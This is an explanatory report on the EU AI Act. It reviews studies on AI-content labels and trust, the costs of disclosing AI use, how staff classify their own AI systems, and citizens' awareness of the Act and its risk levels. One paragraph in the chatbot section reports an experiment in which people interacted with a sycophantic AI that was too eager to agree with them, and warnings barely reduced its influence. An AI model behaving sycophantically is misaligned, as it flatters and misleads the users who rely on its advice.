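Both labels reduce the number of posts the reader believes from 84 to 63. Label A mainly makes the reader doubt false posts, so they make 15 more correct judgements than they would without a label. Label B makes them more suspicious of all posts, true or false, and they make nine fewer correct judgements. A survey that measured only how much people trusted what they read would show the same result for both labels.

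Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured this with a statistic called sensitivity, written d′. It compares the share of true claims that a person believes (the hit rate, H) with the share of false claims they believe (the false alarm rate, FA):

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A person who believes true and false claims equally often scores zero, however trusting they are. Someone who believes 50% of true claims and 32% of false ones scores 0.47, the average in the group without labels. The groups with labels averaged 0.41, the score of someone who believes 50% of true claims and 34% of false ones. So the labels made people worse at telling true from false, but the difference was tiny and only just statistically significant.

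That result depends on the mix of posts. In the experiment, half the claims shown with AI pictures were true and half were false, but a real feed may contain far more of one kind. Judging by the rough percentages above, the label would improve people's judgements of AI pictures if well over half of those pictures came with false claims, and worsen them overall if most illustrated true stories.

### What disclosure costs the person who discloses

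People may also trust someone less after learning that they used AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested this for tasks ranging from communication to data analysis and art, and for AI users such as supervisors, subordinates and professors. Their 13 experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, and participants consistently had less trust in people who disclosed using AI.

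The available figures suggest a substantial effect, but they come second-hand from the blog of Datbot, a software vendor. Clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%, and trust in an advertiser fell by 18%. These percentage drops are not comparable with the results of the other experiments, which are in standard deviations.

Schilke and Reimann found that the trust penalty for disclosing AI use remained when they worded the disclosure differently, when people already knew about the AI use, and when disclosure was compulsory. The penalty was smaller, but did not disappear, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to legitimacy, meaning that people see work done with AI as less proper.

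It is hard to say whether this loss of trust is a mistake, because there is no correct amount of trust in a designer who uses AI, whereas a false claim is false whoever makes it. A client has little reason to trust the designer less if the design is equally good, but the disclosure is useful if the client was paying for the designer's own drawing skills.

People who hide their AI use and are found out lose even more trust than those who disclose it, according to the University of Arizona. A company that thinks only about its reputation therefore has to weigh a certain small loss from disclosure against a possible larger one from being found out.

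The penalty may depend on the setting. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news writing, found that disclosing AI use does not always reduce trust. In an older experiment with Airbnb profiles, people trusted supposedly AI-written profiles less only if they believed that some of the profiles they saw were AI-written and others human-written. This suggests that the penalty could shrink if nearly everyone used AI and said so. That is hard to test, because researchers can tell participants that disclosure is compulsory but cannot easily recreate a society that has grown used to it.

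### Persuasion and chatbots

Knowing that a text comes from AI does not necessarily make it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed policy messages to 1,601 Americans. The messages shifted participants' views by almost 10 percentage points on average, according to PsyPost, and labelling them as AI-generated did not reduce this effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) similarly found that a label made people less interested in a policy but had no significant effect on their support for it.

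A good argument for a policy is just as good if AI wrote it. A reader who is persuaded by it despite an AI label has not made an error, so the label has not necessarily failed. But people who expect labels to protect voters from mass-produced political messages will be disappointed.

Notices on chatbots may change even less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people interacted with a sycophantic AI system, one too eager to agree with its users. A basic notice that the system was AI had no detectable effect. A warning that the system was sycophantic lowered people's trust in its morals by 0.18 standard deviations, and a warning that also described the possible impact lowered it by 0.16. Neither warning made people much less susceptible to the system's advice.

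The basic notice is closest to what the AI Act requires. It probably had no effect because most participants already knew they were dealing with AI. The notice should matter more to a bank customer who thinks a human is replying, but the experiment did not test that situation.

### What the experiments cannot show

Most of these experiments measured people's reactions within minutes of seeing a label. Irfan (2026) warns in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise* that people who see labels every day on social networks may stop noticing them. *A label does not change behavior. The design of a label does*, from the newsletter behavioralinsight, mentions a 2026 study in which the effect of labels on sharing had dropped significantly after 18 days, but this is weak evidence because the newsletter does not name the study. Habituation could also be beneficial, because people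 might stop distrusting true stories with AI pictures.

The experiments also made participants unusually attentive. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told theirs to identify false claims, an instruction people don't get when they open Instagram. Wittenberg and colleagues asked people whether they would share a post but did not observe whether they did. They also ran their experiments in 2023, when far fewer people had used generative AI, and reactions may have changed since.

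Another problem is that many studies show people only human-made content and vary the label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* points out that such designs measure the effect of the label but not that of the content's real source. They can reveal a prejudice against AI, but not whether a correct label helps people more than a wrong one.

A field experiment on a large platform would be much more informative. Researchers could show the EU icon to a random group of users for several months and compare that group's sharing and beliefs with those of users who did not see it.

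### Should labels be compulsory if they lower trust?

The best argument for compulsory labels is that people have a right to know whether AI has made or altered what they see, hear or read, regardless of how labels affect trust. eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, as saying that Europeans have this right. On this view, a company may not hide a relevant fact just because customers would react badly to it.

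Schilke and Reimann's results strengthen the case for a legal duty to disclose. If disclosure reduces trust, a voluntary system gives companies that stay silent an advantage over those that disclose, at least until someone exposes the silent ones. A legal duty removes that advantage if authorities enforce it, although companies that disclose still lose trust. People also seem to want labels. Among Höltervennhoff and colleagues' participants who had seen labels in the experiment, 75.7% wanted them on real social networks and 13.5% did not.

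Opponents of labelling can reply that people want labels partly because they expect too much from them. The label improved judgements of false claims with AI pictures by less than three percentage points, and people who intend to deceive are the least likely to attach one. A charity that illustrates a real famine with a realistic AI picture has to label it, and may lose donations by doing so. The loss of trust from labelling could also encourage publishers to claim the editorial exception for AI-written text after only a superficial review.

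Another objection, from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, is that a generic "AI-generated" label is often not informative enough. In a contribution to the work on the Code, AlgoSoc suggested a quality label linking to information about how a publisher had used AI and what safeguards it had applied. This might reduce the trust penalty, but someone would have to check the publisher's claims, and few people scrolling through a feed would read the details.

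This evidence supports compulsory labels as a way to tell people where content comes from, but gives little support for using them to stop misinformation. The AI Act avoids some of the drawbacks of labelling by requiring visible labels only for deepfakes and certain texts. For a realistic picture of a true event, a deployer could add a sentence to the icon, such as "AI-generated illustration. The flood happened on Tuesday, but this is not a photo of it." This would tell readers what is real as well as what is artificial, and would be easy to test.

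## A trial in which staff classified their own systems

If a company doesn't realise that the AI Act requires it to provide labels, notices or explanations, people won't get them. For most systems, nobody outside the company checks which duties apply before the product goes on sale, so compliance starts with the provider classifying its own system.

A provider can misclassify its system in either direction. Suppose a firm sells software that plans warehouse shifts. If the software assigns work according to employees' past behaviour, it is high-risk. A firm that overlooks this will be selling an unlawful product once the high-risk rules apply, and could be fined. If the software looks only at expected customer numbers, it is probably not high-risk, and a firm that thinks otherwise will pay for paperwork it does not need. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe,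 cites a 2021 estimate that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 on compliance for one product in the first year. A start-up might drop the product rather than pay that much.

Authorities can review an exemption that a provider has registered, but they will find it harder to discover a system whose provider never realised it was on the high-risk list.

### The tool and its 78 users

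In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) studied how people without legal training cope with classifying AI systems. They built a web tool that turns Articles 2, 3, 5, 6 and 50 into a series of questions, and two legal experts checked it. The users were 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. All three researchers work for Siemens, but they do not say which company they studied.

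In the first round, 11 people each classified a real AI project of their own, such as software that controls heating and ventilation in buildings. At least two researchers watched by video call. In the second round, 67 people worked alone after a short tutorial. The tool recorded their clicks, and they filled in a questionnaire afterwards.

### Fight detection on trains

One of the 11 projects analyses live video from cameras in trains for movements that resemble a fight. Schnitzer and colleagues do not report how its product owner, an engineer moderately familiar with the Act, classified it. The table lists the tool's questions in order, with the likely answers under current law.

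| Question | Likely answer for the train cameras |
|---|---|
| Does the system have a link to the EU? (Article 2) | Yes, if the trains run there |
| Does an exclusion apply, such as military use? (Article 2) | No |
| Does it infer its outputs rather than only follow fixed rules? (Article 3) | Yes, if it learned from examples what a fight looks like |
| Is it intended for a prohibited practice? (Article 5) | No |
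| Is it a product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of one? (Article 6(1)) | Unclear |
| Is its use on the high-risk list? (Annex III) | Probably not; the infrastructure entry covers road traffic but not railways |
| Does an exemption apply, and does the system profile people? (Article 6(3)) | Matters only for listed uses |
| Does it interact directly with people? (Article 50) | Probably not; it only films passengers |
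| Could it generate synthetic content? (Article 50) | No |
| Does it recognise emotions or categorise people biometrically? (Article 50) | No |

A small change to the product could alter several answers. If the provider updated the software to spot passengers who look as if they are about to attack someone, the software would infer intentions from their bodies. That counts as emotion recognition, which is on the high-risk list. Because guards work on the train, the workplace ban could also apply, unless the provider could rely on the safety exception.

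The current version's classification depends on whether fight detection is a safety component of the train. The product owner has to decide this because trains need an outside assessment before they enter service. If it is a safety component, the system is high-risk, but its detailed requirements will come through railway law rather than directly from the AI Act. Schnitzer and colleagues left sectors regulated this way out of their scheme.

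### Where people got stuck

The 11 observed participants struggled with several basic terms. Some could not tell whether their software was an "AI system". Others were unsure about "safety component", "direct interaction with natural persons" and "synthetically generated content". Systems with many functions, or still in development, were harder to classify because their purpose was not yet clear.

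Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 said they had trouble with particular questions. Nine of those 21 named the question about product law. To answer it, they had to know which of 20 EU laws might apply to their product and whether that law requires an outside assessment. Schnitzer and colleagues consider this more than most practitioners can reasonably know.

Several of the observed participants also read the bans as covering any misuse they could imagine. Such a reader might classify the train cameras as prohibited because the police could one day add face recognition. Schnitzer and colleagues report that this reading often led to wrong classifications. They blame the wording of Article 5, which describes actions and their results rather than types of system.

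But ignoring misuse completely would also be wrong. The tool's question is whether a system is "intended to" do something prohibited, but the bans on manipulation and on sexual content can apply without that intention. The maker of an image generator with poor safeguards could truthfully answer no and still be breaking the law.

Users mostly looked for help in definitions and examples. Only six of the 67 (9%) opened an expert's contact details, yet in the questionnaire users rated access to an expert as the most helpful kind of support. Opinions were divided, probably because an expert is valuable mainly to people who are stuck. Links to the text of the law helped least. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore recommend an official catalogue of classified examples, with reasons. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, from May 2026, now contain many examples. DLA Piper's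 *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) attributes their late publication to the Commission's wish to include stakeholders' comments.

### What a safety component is

Under the AI Act, a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. The European Commission gives examples of both. Software that stops a robot when a person comes too close has a safety function. Software that times the closing of lift doors may be meant only to make the lift efficient, but it also counts because a fault could injure someone.

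The EU's Machinery Regulation defines "safety component" more narrowly than the AI Act. Under the regulation, a component counts only if it fulfils a safety function, its failure would endanger people, and it is placed on the market separately. If a manufacturer builds software that stops its own robots and never sells that software separately, the software is therefore a safety component under the AI Act but not under machinery law. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that an engineer who knows the machinery definition can misclassify a system without noticing.

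The European Union acknowledged in its 2026 amendment that the AI Act's definition was not clear enough for providers and risked making too many systems high-risk. It kept the two alternatives and added four clarifications:

- A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- A system is not a safety component if its only use is for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
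- Such a system is a safety component after all if its failure would endanger health and safety.
- A product does not meet the condition of needing an outside assessment if it needs one only because of other risks, such as radio interference.

The new text makes it easier to rule out a feature that recommends music in a toy as a safety component, but providers still have to work out what happens when their software fails. They cannot settle that by labelling the software "performance optimisation". In one of the Commission's examples, software that makes a gas boiler burn fuel more efficiently is a safety component if a fault could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. Software that only adjusts the heating schedule to a family's habits is not, if the worst result is a cold room or a higher bill.

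The conflict with machinery law also remains, because Article 6(1) of the AI Act still determines which AI in machinery is high-risk. So engineers in that industry will still have to use both definitions.

The amendment helps the nine people who had trouble with product law even less. They still have to know the relevant laws, and most people would misread the condition that a product be "required to undergo" an outside assessment. According to the Commission's draft, a product can meet this condition even if its manufacturer chooses to follow official standards and no outside assessor ever sees it. A toy manufacturer that took the tool's question literally could therefore answer it wrongly.

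The provider's description of the train camera software matters more than before. If the provider advertises it as protecting passengers from violence, the software appears to have a safety function. The provider could object that the function has to relate to the train, which doesn't cause fights, but the new definition refers to risks to people without specifying their source. If the provider advertises the software only as saving staff from watching screens, it still has to consider whether a missed fight would endanger someone, as it might if the railway had cut its patrols because it relied on the cameras.

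### Confidence and correct answers

Half of the observed participants who rated their confidence felt confident using the tool on their own. Ten of the 11 returned the questionnaire, so that is at most five people. Only 25% agreed that the wording had made questions difficult, but the researchers had sometimes explained a question when someone asked.

Schnitzer and colleagues saw people misclassify systems but did not publish an error rate or report checking the answers of the 67 who worked alone. Some of the 46 who did not report trouble with particular questions may have confidently used the wrong definition. The study had no comparison group without the tool, so it cannot show how much the tool helped.

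The participants all worked for one industrial company. The researchers collected the data before the Commission published its guidelines on the definition of AI and on the bans in February 2025, so some of the confusion may have lessened since then. Participants worked without the company's lawyers, which Schnitzer and colleagues argue resembled the situation in a small firm. That is reasonable, but employees of a large industrial company probably know more about product law than those of a software start-up, so a small firm might do worse.

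In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) measured how accurately people classified AI systems under a draft of the Act. They gave 16 people, seven with a legal background, short descriptions of AI systems. Each person classified four systems after reading the relevant parts of the draft, then four others with the help of a decision tree.

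Participants classified the easier cases, which came from the draft itself, correctly 65.6% of the time without the tree and 71.9% with it. Each percentage is based on 32 answers, so the improvement is only two more correct answers and could easily be due to chance. Practice may also have helped, since everyone used the tree second. The more important result is that people who work with AI got roughly a third of the easier cases wrong.

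Even that figure depends on a debatable answer key. Nearly half of those who used the tree classified software that recognises patients' emotions as "limited risk", while Hanif and colleagues counted it as high-risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with most emotion recognition through a transparency duty, so those participants had good grounds for their answer.

Agreement between participants was also low. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the decision tree raised agreement on the easier cases from 0.32 to 0.44 but lowered it on the harder ones from 0.23 to 0.09. A decision tree cannot settle disagreements about what counts as harm. One of the harder cases was a system that measures a truck driver's tiredness and plays a sound to keep them driving longer. Some participants thought this violated human dignity, and others thought it would benefit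 drivers.

### When specialists cannot decide either

Classification can be difficult for specialists too. appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, reviewed 106 systems for *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), using drafts of the Act. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not classify the other 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases included systems in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

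Part of this uncertainty came from missing details about some systems rather than from the law, as appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes. Providers know their own products, so they should be able to resolve some of these cases. The review predates the Article 6(3) exemptions, which have moved some systems out of the high-risk group and given providers another test to apply.

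In its 2026 follow-up, the appliedAI Institute for Europe assessed 628 German AI start-ups against the final Act and could not classify 69 of them (11%). The two samples are too different to compare, so the lower share may not reflect progress. A language model classified the start-ups from their websites, and people then reviewed the results. One unclear case was software that predicts battery performance, because its status depended on whether it had a safety function where a customer used it.

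Of the start-ups that the institute could classify, 25.4% were high-risk. The institute concluded that the Commission's 2021 estimate of 5% to 15% was too low for German start-ups. But the Commission was estimating the share of AI applications, while the institute counted a start-up as high-risk if any one of its products was. The start-ups had 2,451 uses of AI in total. If each of the 142 high-risk start-ups had only one high-risk use, about 6% of uses would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range.

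### Does understanding lead to compliance?

Based on these studies, honest mistakes seem likely, especially in firms without lawyers. The studies do not show how many unlawful products will result, because none of them followed a system to market. A company may correct an employee's first answer before launch, and it can pay for advice, so not everyone who builds a system needs to understand the law.

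Also, understanding the rules helps only if a firm wants to follow them. Providers define the intended purpose of their own systems, so a firm that knows the Act well can describe a safety function as a convenience in its manuals and advertising. The failure test is harder to manipulate because an authority can examine the design and work out what would happen if the software failed.

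## What citizens know of the Act and how they rank the risks

Most people in the surveys below had never heard of the AI Act, but they still had opinions about AI. In 2026, researchers compared such opinions directly with the Act's risk levels.

### Who has heard of the AI Act?

In Germany, 72% of 1,001 people surveyed by the polling firm Forsa said they had never heard of the Act, according to The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act*. The TÜV Association, a technical inspection and certification organisation, commissioned the survey. It almost certainly took place in October 2024, the date Valve World Expo's *AI in the workplace* gives for a Forsa survey with the same client and number of respondents. The Act had been in force for two months by then, but none of its bans applied yet. Awareness may well have risen since, especially after the outcry over Grok.

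Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed an earlier Forsa telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany, conducted in June 2023. About 23% had heard of the EU's planned AI rules. Awareness may have risen slightly between the two surveys, from 23% to at most 28%, but differences in wording could also explain the change.

The best comparison between countries, *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues, 2023), uses even older data. It surveyed 4,006 people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Spain and Sweden in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. Only 29.8% knew of the proposal, while 65.6% had heard of the GDPR, partly because the GDPR had applied for three years and had come with a large information campaign. The participants belonged to an online panel and were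 better educated than the average European, so public awareness of the proposal was probably lower.

All three surveys measured only whether people had heard of the rules. Someone who remembers the Act's name from a headline may not know that they can complain about a banned system, or that people must be told when they are talking to a chatbot.

Companies knew more than the public. In September 2024, 24% of German companies had never heard of the Act, according to the digital industry association Bitkom (2024). But only 3% had looked at it closely, and 16% did not intend to look at it at all.

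Awareness of the Act in Germany depended heavily on interest in AI. Cremaschi and colleagues estimate that 40% of people who were very interested in AI had heard of the EU's rules, compared with 7% of those who were not interested at all. Awareness also varied with politics, from 29% among left-wing voters to 19% among right-wing voters. News about the Act therefore mostly reaches people who already follow AI, although tools that rank job applicants can also affect people who don't.

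### How researchers tested the risk levels on the public

For *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, Lima, Gasiola and colleagues (2026) began with a list of 158 possible uses of AI, taken from the Act, the documents that preceded it and, for everyday uses, their own experience. The two team members with a legal background then classified each use as prohibited, high-risk or, if it was neither, minimal-risk. The team dropped uses it could not classify clearly and refined the rest.

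The final list had 48 systems:

- **10 prohibited**, such as inferring students' emotions in class, or scoring people's social media profiles to decide whether they get financial assistance
- **26 high-risk**, such as grading exams, deciding promotions and assessing creditworthiness
- **12 minimal-risk**, such as summarising books and recommending music

Without borderline cases like the fight detection cameras on trains, the levels should have been easier to tell apart than they are in practice.

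The survey company Qualtrics recruited participants in Germany, Spain, France and the United States, with quotas for age and gender. The analysis covers 1,413 people, although the abstract lists 1,421. Each participant read the Act's definitions of "AI system" and "risk", answered comprehension questions about both, and then judged four randomly chosen systems without being told how the Act classified them.

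For each system, participants rated the risk to 13 rights and values, including health, equality, liberty and democracy, on a scale from 0 (no risk) to 6 (extreme risk). They then said whether the system should be banned, "regulated in some way" or not regulated. For the last system they rated, they also rated the importance of ten of the Act's requirements, such as accurate results, technical documentation and human oversight.

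Some people give high scores to everything, which could distort a comparison if they happened to see more of the prohibited systems. Lima and colleagues therefore used a statistical model with a separate baseline for each participant. The model also had a baseline for each system, so that one unusually frightening example would not be taken as evidence about a whole risk level. When they compared several pairs of levels, they required stronger evidence for each difference, because some differences will appear by chance if enough pairs are compared.

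### Moderate risk, and rules for everything

Participants considered all 48 systems moderately risky. Across all systems, the average rating was highest for the protection of personal data, at 3.76, and lowest for the environment, at 2.57.

Respondents put the levels in roughly the Act's order. Prohibited systems scored clearly higher than minimal-risk systems on every right and value except intellectual property, but the largest difference, for liberty, was only 0.67 points on the seven-point scale. Prohibited and high-risk systems differed clearly only on liberty, democracy and freedom of expression, by about 0.27 points each.

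Their views on regulation were even more uniform. The table shows the shares that the published regression results imply.

| Level under the Act | Ban it | Regulate it in some way | Do not regulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 17.6% | 77.0% | 5.4% |
| High-risk | 13.6% | 80.2% | 6.2% |
| Minimal-risk | 8.5% | 80.9% | 10.6% |

Participants were about twice as likely to want a ban on a system the Act prohibits as on a minimal-risk one, but few wanted to ban either. The least popular prohibited systems included one that alters a person's face in a political advertisement and one that guesses people's political orientation from their appearance and behaviour. Even for these, only about one in four participants chose a ban.

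People who saw more risk supported bans somewhat more. Each extra point of perceived risk to equality was associated with 2.1 percentage points more support for a ban, and each extra point of perceived risk to liberty with 1.3 points more.

Respondents rated each of the Act's requirements as similarly important for every system. Average importance ranged from 4.05 for human oversight to 4.58 for accuracy, robustness and safety, on a scale from 0 to 6. The largest difference between risk levels was for technical documentation, which scored only 0.35 points higher for high-risk systems than for minimal-risk ones.

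Lima and colleagues describe the differences between countries as small, which is true of the risk ratings but less convincing for bans. Americans were about 11 percentage points more likely than Spaniards to want a ban, a larger gap than the nine points between prohibited and minimal-risk systems.

### How the questions may have shaped the answers

The study did not show participants the Act's transparency duties as a separate level. Several of the 12 "minimal-risk" systems, including a chatbot for small talk and a program that writes novels, are subject to transparency duties under Article 50. In their conference slides, Lima and colleagues draw "limited risk" as a band running alongside the other three levels, which represents the law better than the official pyramid.

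This makes the public look further from the Act than it may be. Someone who wanted the small-talk chatbot to identify itself as AI would have agreed with the Act and chosen "regulated in some way". In the study, that answer counts as wanting the high-risk rules. The GDPR already regulates music recommenders that use personal data, so "regulated in some way" is accurate for them too.

The weak support for bans has a similar problem, because Article 5 prohibits narrow practices and several descriptions left out what makes them illegal. One system tracks pedestrians in a park in real time to prevent pickpocketing. Its description mentions neither police nor identification, although the ban on live identification depends on both. Another system infers people's income to target them with political advertising, but its description omits the distorted behaviour and significant harm that the ban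 on exploitation requires. Lima and colleagues reasonably left out harm because mentioning it could have pushed participants towards a ban. As a result, a participant who rejected a ban on a system as described did not necessarily disagree with Article 5.

Most of the risk questions also asked about "your" rights, such as "your access to a fair trial". The participants were about 51 on average, so few would have expected software that reads students' emotions to affect them personally, and European citizens have little to fear from a tool that screens visa applications. They could have given such systems modest risk ratings even if they recognised a serious danger to students or migrants.

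Averages can hide large risks too. If two of ten prohibited systems seriously threaten free expression and score 5 for it, while the other eight hardly affect it and score 2, the average for the prohibited level is only 2.6. Lima and colleagues suggest that participants whose views matched the Act would have rated prohibited systems at around 6, but the Act does not require a banned practice to endanger every right, so emotion recognition in schools can be unacceptable even if it has no effect on the environment.

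Finally, the survey was repetitive. Participants made 52 judgements about risk, 13 for each of four systems, and some were strange, such as how much danger a film recommender poses to a fair trial. A bored or puzzled participant could easily have settled on "moderate". The attention check would have caught people who were not reading at all, but probably not everyone who had stopped thinking hard.

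None of this accounts for the main result, because the ratings were close together even though participants had no difficulty understanding what a book summary or a promotion decision is.

### Can people not tell the risks apart, or do they want minimum rules?

Lima and colleagues offer two main explanations. People may know that AI can be dangerous without distinguishing between more and less dangerous systems, in which case better AI literacy might help. Or they may want minimum standards for all AI, similar to the GDPR, which covers nearly all processing of personal data and requires stronger safeguards where the risk is higher.

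Both explanations could be partly right. The narrow range of risk ratings is better evidence that people do not distinguish the risks, because wanting rules for everything is no reason to rate a music recommender almost as risky as a tool that decides who gets fired. The importance ratings fit a wish for minimum rules, but participants did not have to consider the rules' drawbacks. They might have rated technical documentation for a book summariser as less important if they had been told that it could raise the product's price or keep a small company from offering it.

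Lima and colleagues also mention that the descriptions were short. A participant who read "monitor employees' performance" might have pictured anything from a sales chart to constant surveillance, and answered cautiously to allow for both.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would explain the Act to a randomly chosen half of the participants, including the reasons for its risk levels and the laws that already apply to all AI. Both halves would then judge systems that the explanation had not mentioned. They would choose between no new rules, a notice, basic standards, the full high-risk requirements, a ban with exceptions and a complete ban, each with a rough cost. These options would replace the single answer "regulated in some way".

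| Effect of the explanation on risk ratings | Effect on the rules people choose | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| They spread out | People choose different rules for different risks | People had not distinguished the risks before |
| They spread out | People still want basic standards for everything | People understand the levels but prefer minimum rules |
| They stay close together | People still want similar rules for everything | The explanation failed, or people disagree with lawmakers about the risks |

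Participants might repeat what they had just learned. Researchers could check for this by having a third group read an equally long explanation of an imaginary law that applies the same basic standards to all AI. If each group came to favour the law it had read about, the explanations would have persuaded people rather than helped them judge.

### What other surveys say about minimum rules

The Commission had asked a similar question in a public consultation from February to June 2020, before it wrote the Act. Lima and colleagues report that 55% of businesses and 39% of citizens agreed that mandatory requirements should apply only to high-risk AI. The final Act is closer to the businesses' view, although its transparency duties also apply to systems that are not high-risk.

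The consultation is weak evidence about the general public because the 406 citizens who responded had chosen to take part, and those who did not agree may have had no opinion. But people who answer a Commission consultation on AI probably understand the idea of risk levels better than most. Their scepticism therefore slightly supports the view that people want minimum rules even when they understand the alternative. A later round of feedback on the Commission's more concrete plans drew only seven responses from citizens.

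By contrast, respondents in AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) generally agreed that only high-risk AI should be regulated. The research programme surveyed 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States in April 2025. They also wanted governments to decide when AI is safe, and users to have a right to complain.

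The wording could explain much of this contrast. Survey participants tend to agree with statements that sound sensible, and AlgoSoc's statement had already separated high-risk AI systems from the rest, while Lima and colleagues' participants had to do this themselves. People may accept risk levels in principle but have trouble assigning systems to them. Americans took part in both surveys, so differences between countries are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

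Broad survey questions about AI draw wide agreement but reveal little about people's views on the Act's risk levels. In a Eurobarometer survey from February and March 2026, 80% of Europeans favoured careful regulation of AI and 15% favoured development without restrictions, according to HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly*. Both supporters of the Act and people who want the same rules for all AI could have chosen careful regulation. In another Eurobarometer survey, of 25,904 people in June 2026, respondents considered clear labels on AI-made content a priority, according to CADE's *Eurobarometer shows strong EU concern over children’s online safety*.

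### Does knowing the rules raise trust?

Many people who want more public information about the Act expect it to increase trust in AI or its regulators. Respondents to a survey by Scantamburlo and colleagues seemed to agree. When asked what would increase their trust, 76% rated laws by a national authority as important, and 71% agreed that education would help. However, people don't always predict their own reactions well. Only 61% said they would take a free course on AI, and only half of those who knew little about AI were interested. National governments also ranked second to last among the bodies that respondents trusted to ensure that AI is beneficial, which may make it harder to build trust through national laws.

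In the TÜV Association's survey, 68% of respondents had little or no confidence that German and European policy would limit the harms of AI. The Decoder suggests that this reflects a general distrust of politics, since most respondents had never heard of the Act. This is plausible, but the two totals do not show whether knowing about the Act makes a difference. If 28 of 100 people have heard of the Act and 68 lack confidence, all 28 could be among the 68, or all could be among the other 32. To show whether it makes a difference, the TÜV Association would have to publish separate confidence figures for respondents who had heard of the Act and those who had not.

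Cremaschi and colleagues used the German government's 2023 survey to build a statistical network that shows which answers help to predict others. Whether people had heard of the EU's rules explained only 0.3% of the variation in their support for legal requirements, 0.3% in their fear that AI would become uncontrollable, and 1.8% in whether they saw AI as a risk or an opportunity. None of these questions measures trust exactly, but the one about fear of losing control comes close.

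About 90% of respondents already wanted legal requirements, so support had little room to rise. Although 77% had never heard of the EU's rules, only about 8% said they did not know whether the rules were appropriate. Most were presumably reacting to a short description or guessing.

The German survey on face recognition found that people who had heard of the AI Act were more in favour of a ban. This is the opposite of what one might expect if learning about the law reassured people.

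Such correlations cannot show whether awareness of the law raises or lowers trust. People who are interested in AI are more likely both to hear about the law and to see AI as an opportunity, so awareness could appear to raise trust even if it has no effect. Worried people may also seek out information about regulation, which would make awareness appear to lower trust. Cremaschi and colleagues cannot distinguish these possibilities with their network, because they assumed from the start that attitudes to AI do not influence how much people read about it.

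Changes over time are no more conclusive. In the Eurobarometer survey, 51% of Europeans thought the EU protected their digital rights well, according to HTN. That was up from 44% in 2025, when 41% thought their rights were not well protected, according to the Lisbon Council's *Public Perception*. The increase is encouraging for the Commission, but digital rights include much more than AI, and the AI Act's transparency duties and high-risk rules did not yet apply. In the same months, half of Germans worried that there were too few rules and controls for AI, according to Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026). Among Germans who did not use AI, 44% cited a lack of trust, which could mean they expected wrong answers or feared for their data.

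The experiment on the Act's risk levels could also test trust if researchers asked both halves of the sample how much they trusted AI and its regulators. The result might depend on how much the explanation left out. People who learn that recruitment software must meet strict requirements may feel safer. If they also learn that the provider checks its own compliance and that the requirements do not apply until December 2027, they may feel less safe than before.

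Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt object, more fundamentally, that the Act conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. A job applicant who wonders whether to trust a ranking tool may also want to know whether the employer treats people fairly and whether anyone reads complaints. The applicant could learn that the tool meets every requirement and still not know either of these things.

Defenders of the Act can reply that a law can only give people better reasons to trust AI, not create that trust directly. Besides limiting risk, the Act provides for notices, complaints and a right to an explanation. This is a good defence of the rules, but it does not justify promising that people will trust AI once they know about the rules.

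The objection also affects what an experiment on trust should measure. Researchers could describe two recruitment tools, only one of which has been tested for discrimination by its provider, and see whether people who know the Act trust the tested tool more than the untested one.

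## Who has to explain the Act, and to whom

Most people have never heard of the AI Act, and the Act does not clearly require anyone to tell the general public which uses of AI are illegal or how to complain about them. It does require companies to support their staff in learning about AI and to notify people in certain situations.

### The old and new Article 4

AI literacy means the skills and knowledge people need to use AI with awareness of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The Act's definition includes affected persons, such as job applicants. But Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, covers only employees and others who operate or use AI systems on a company's behalf.

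The 2024 version of the Act, quoted in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy. The 2026 version requires measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but companies do not have to guarantee "any specific level" for any individual.

Suppose an estate agency uses AI to write property descriptions. It gives everyone a 45-minute introduction to the tool, but one employee, Marek, still doesn't realise that the tool can invent details, and he advertises a flat with a balcony that doesn't exist. Under the 2024 text, an authority could have asked whether Marek knew enough for his job and, if not, whether the agency could have done more, for example by checking what he had understood. Under the new text, the authority can only ask whether the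 agency took suitable measures to help him learn.

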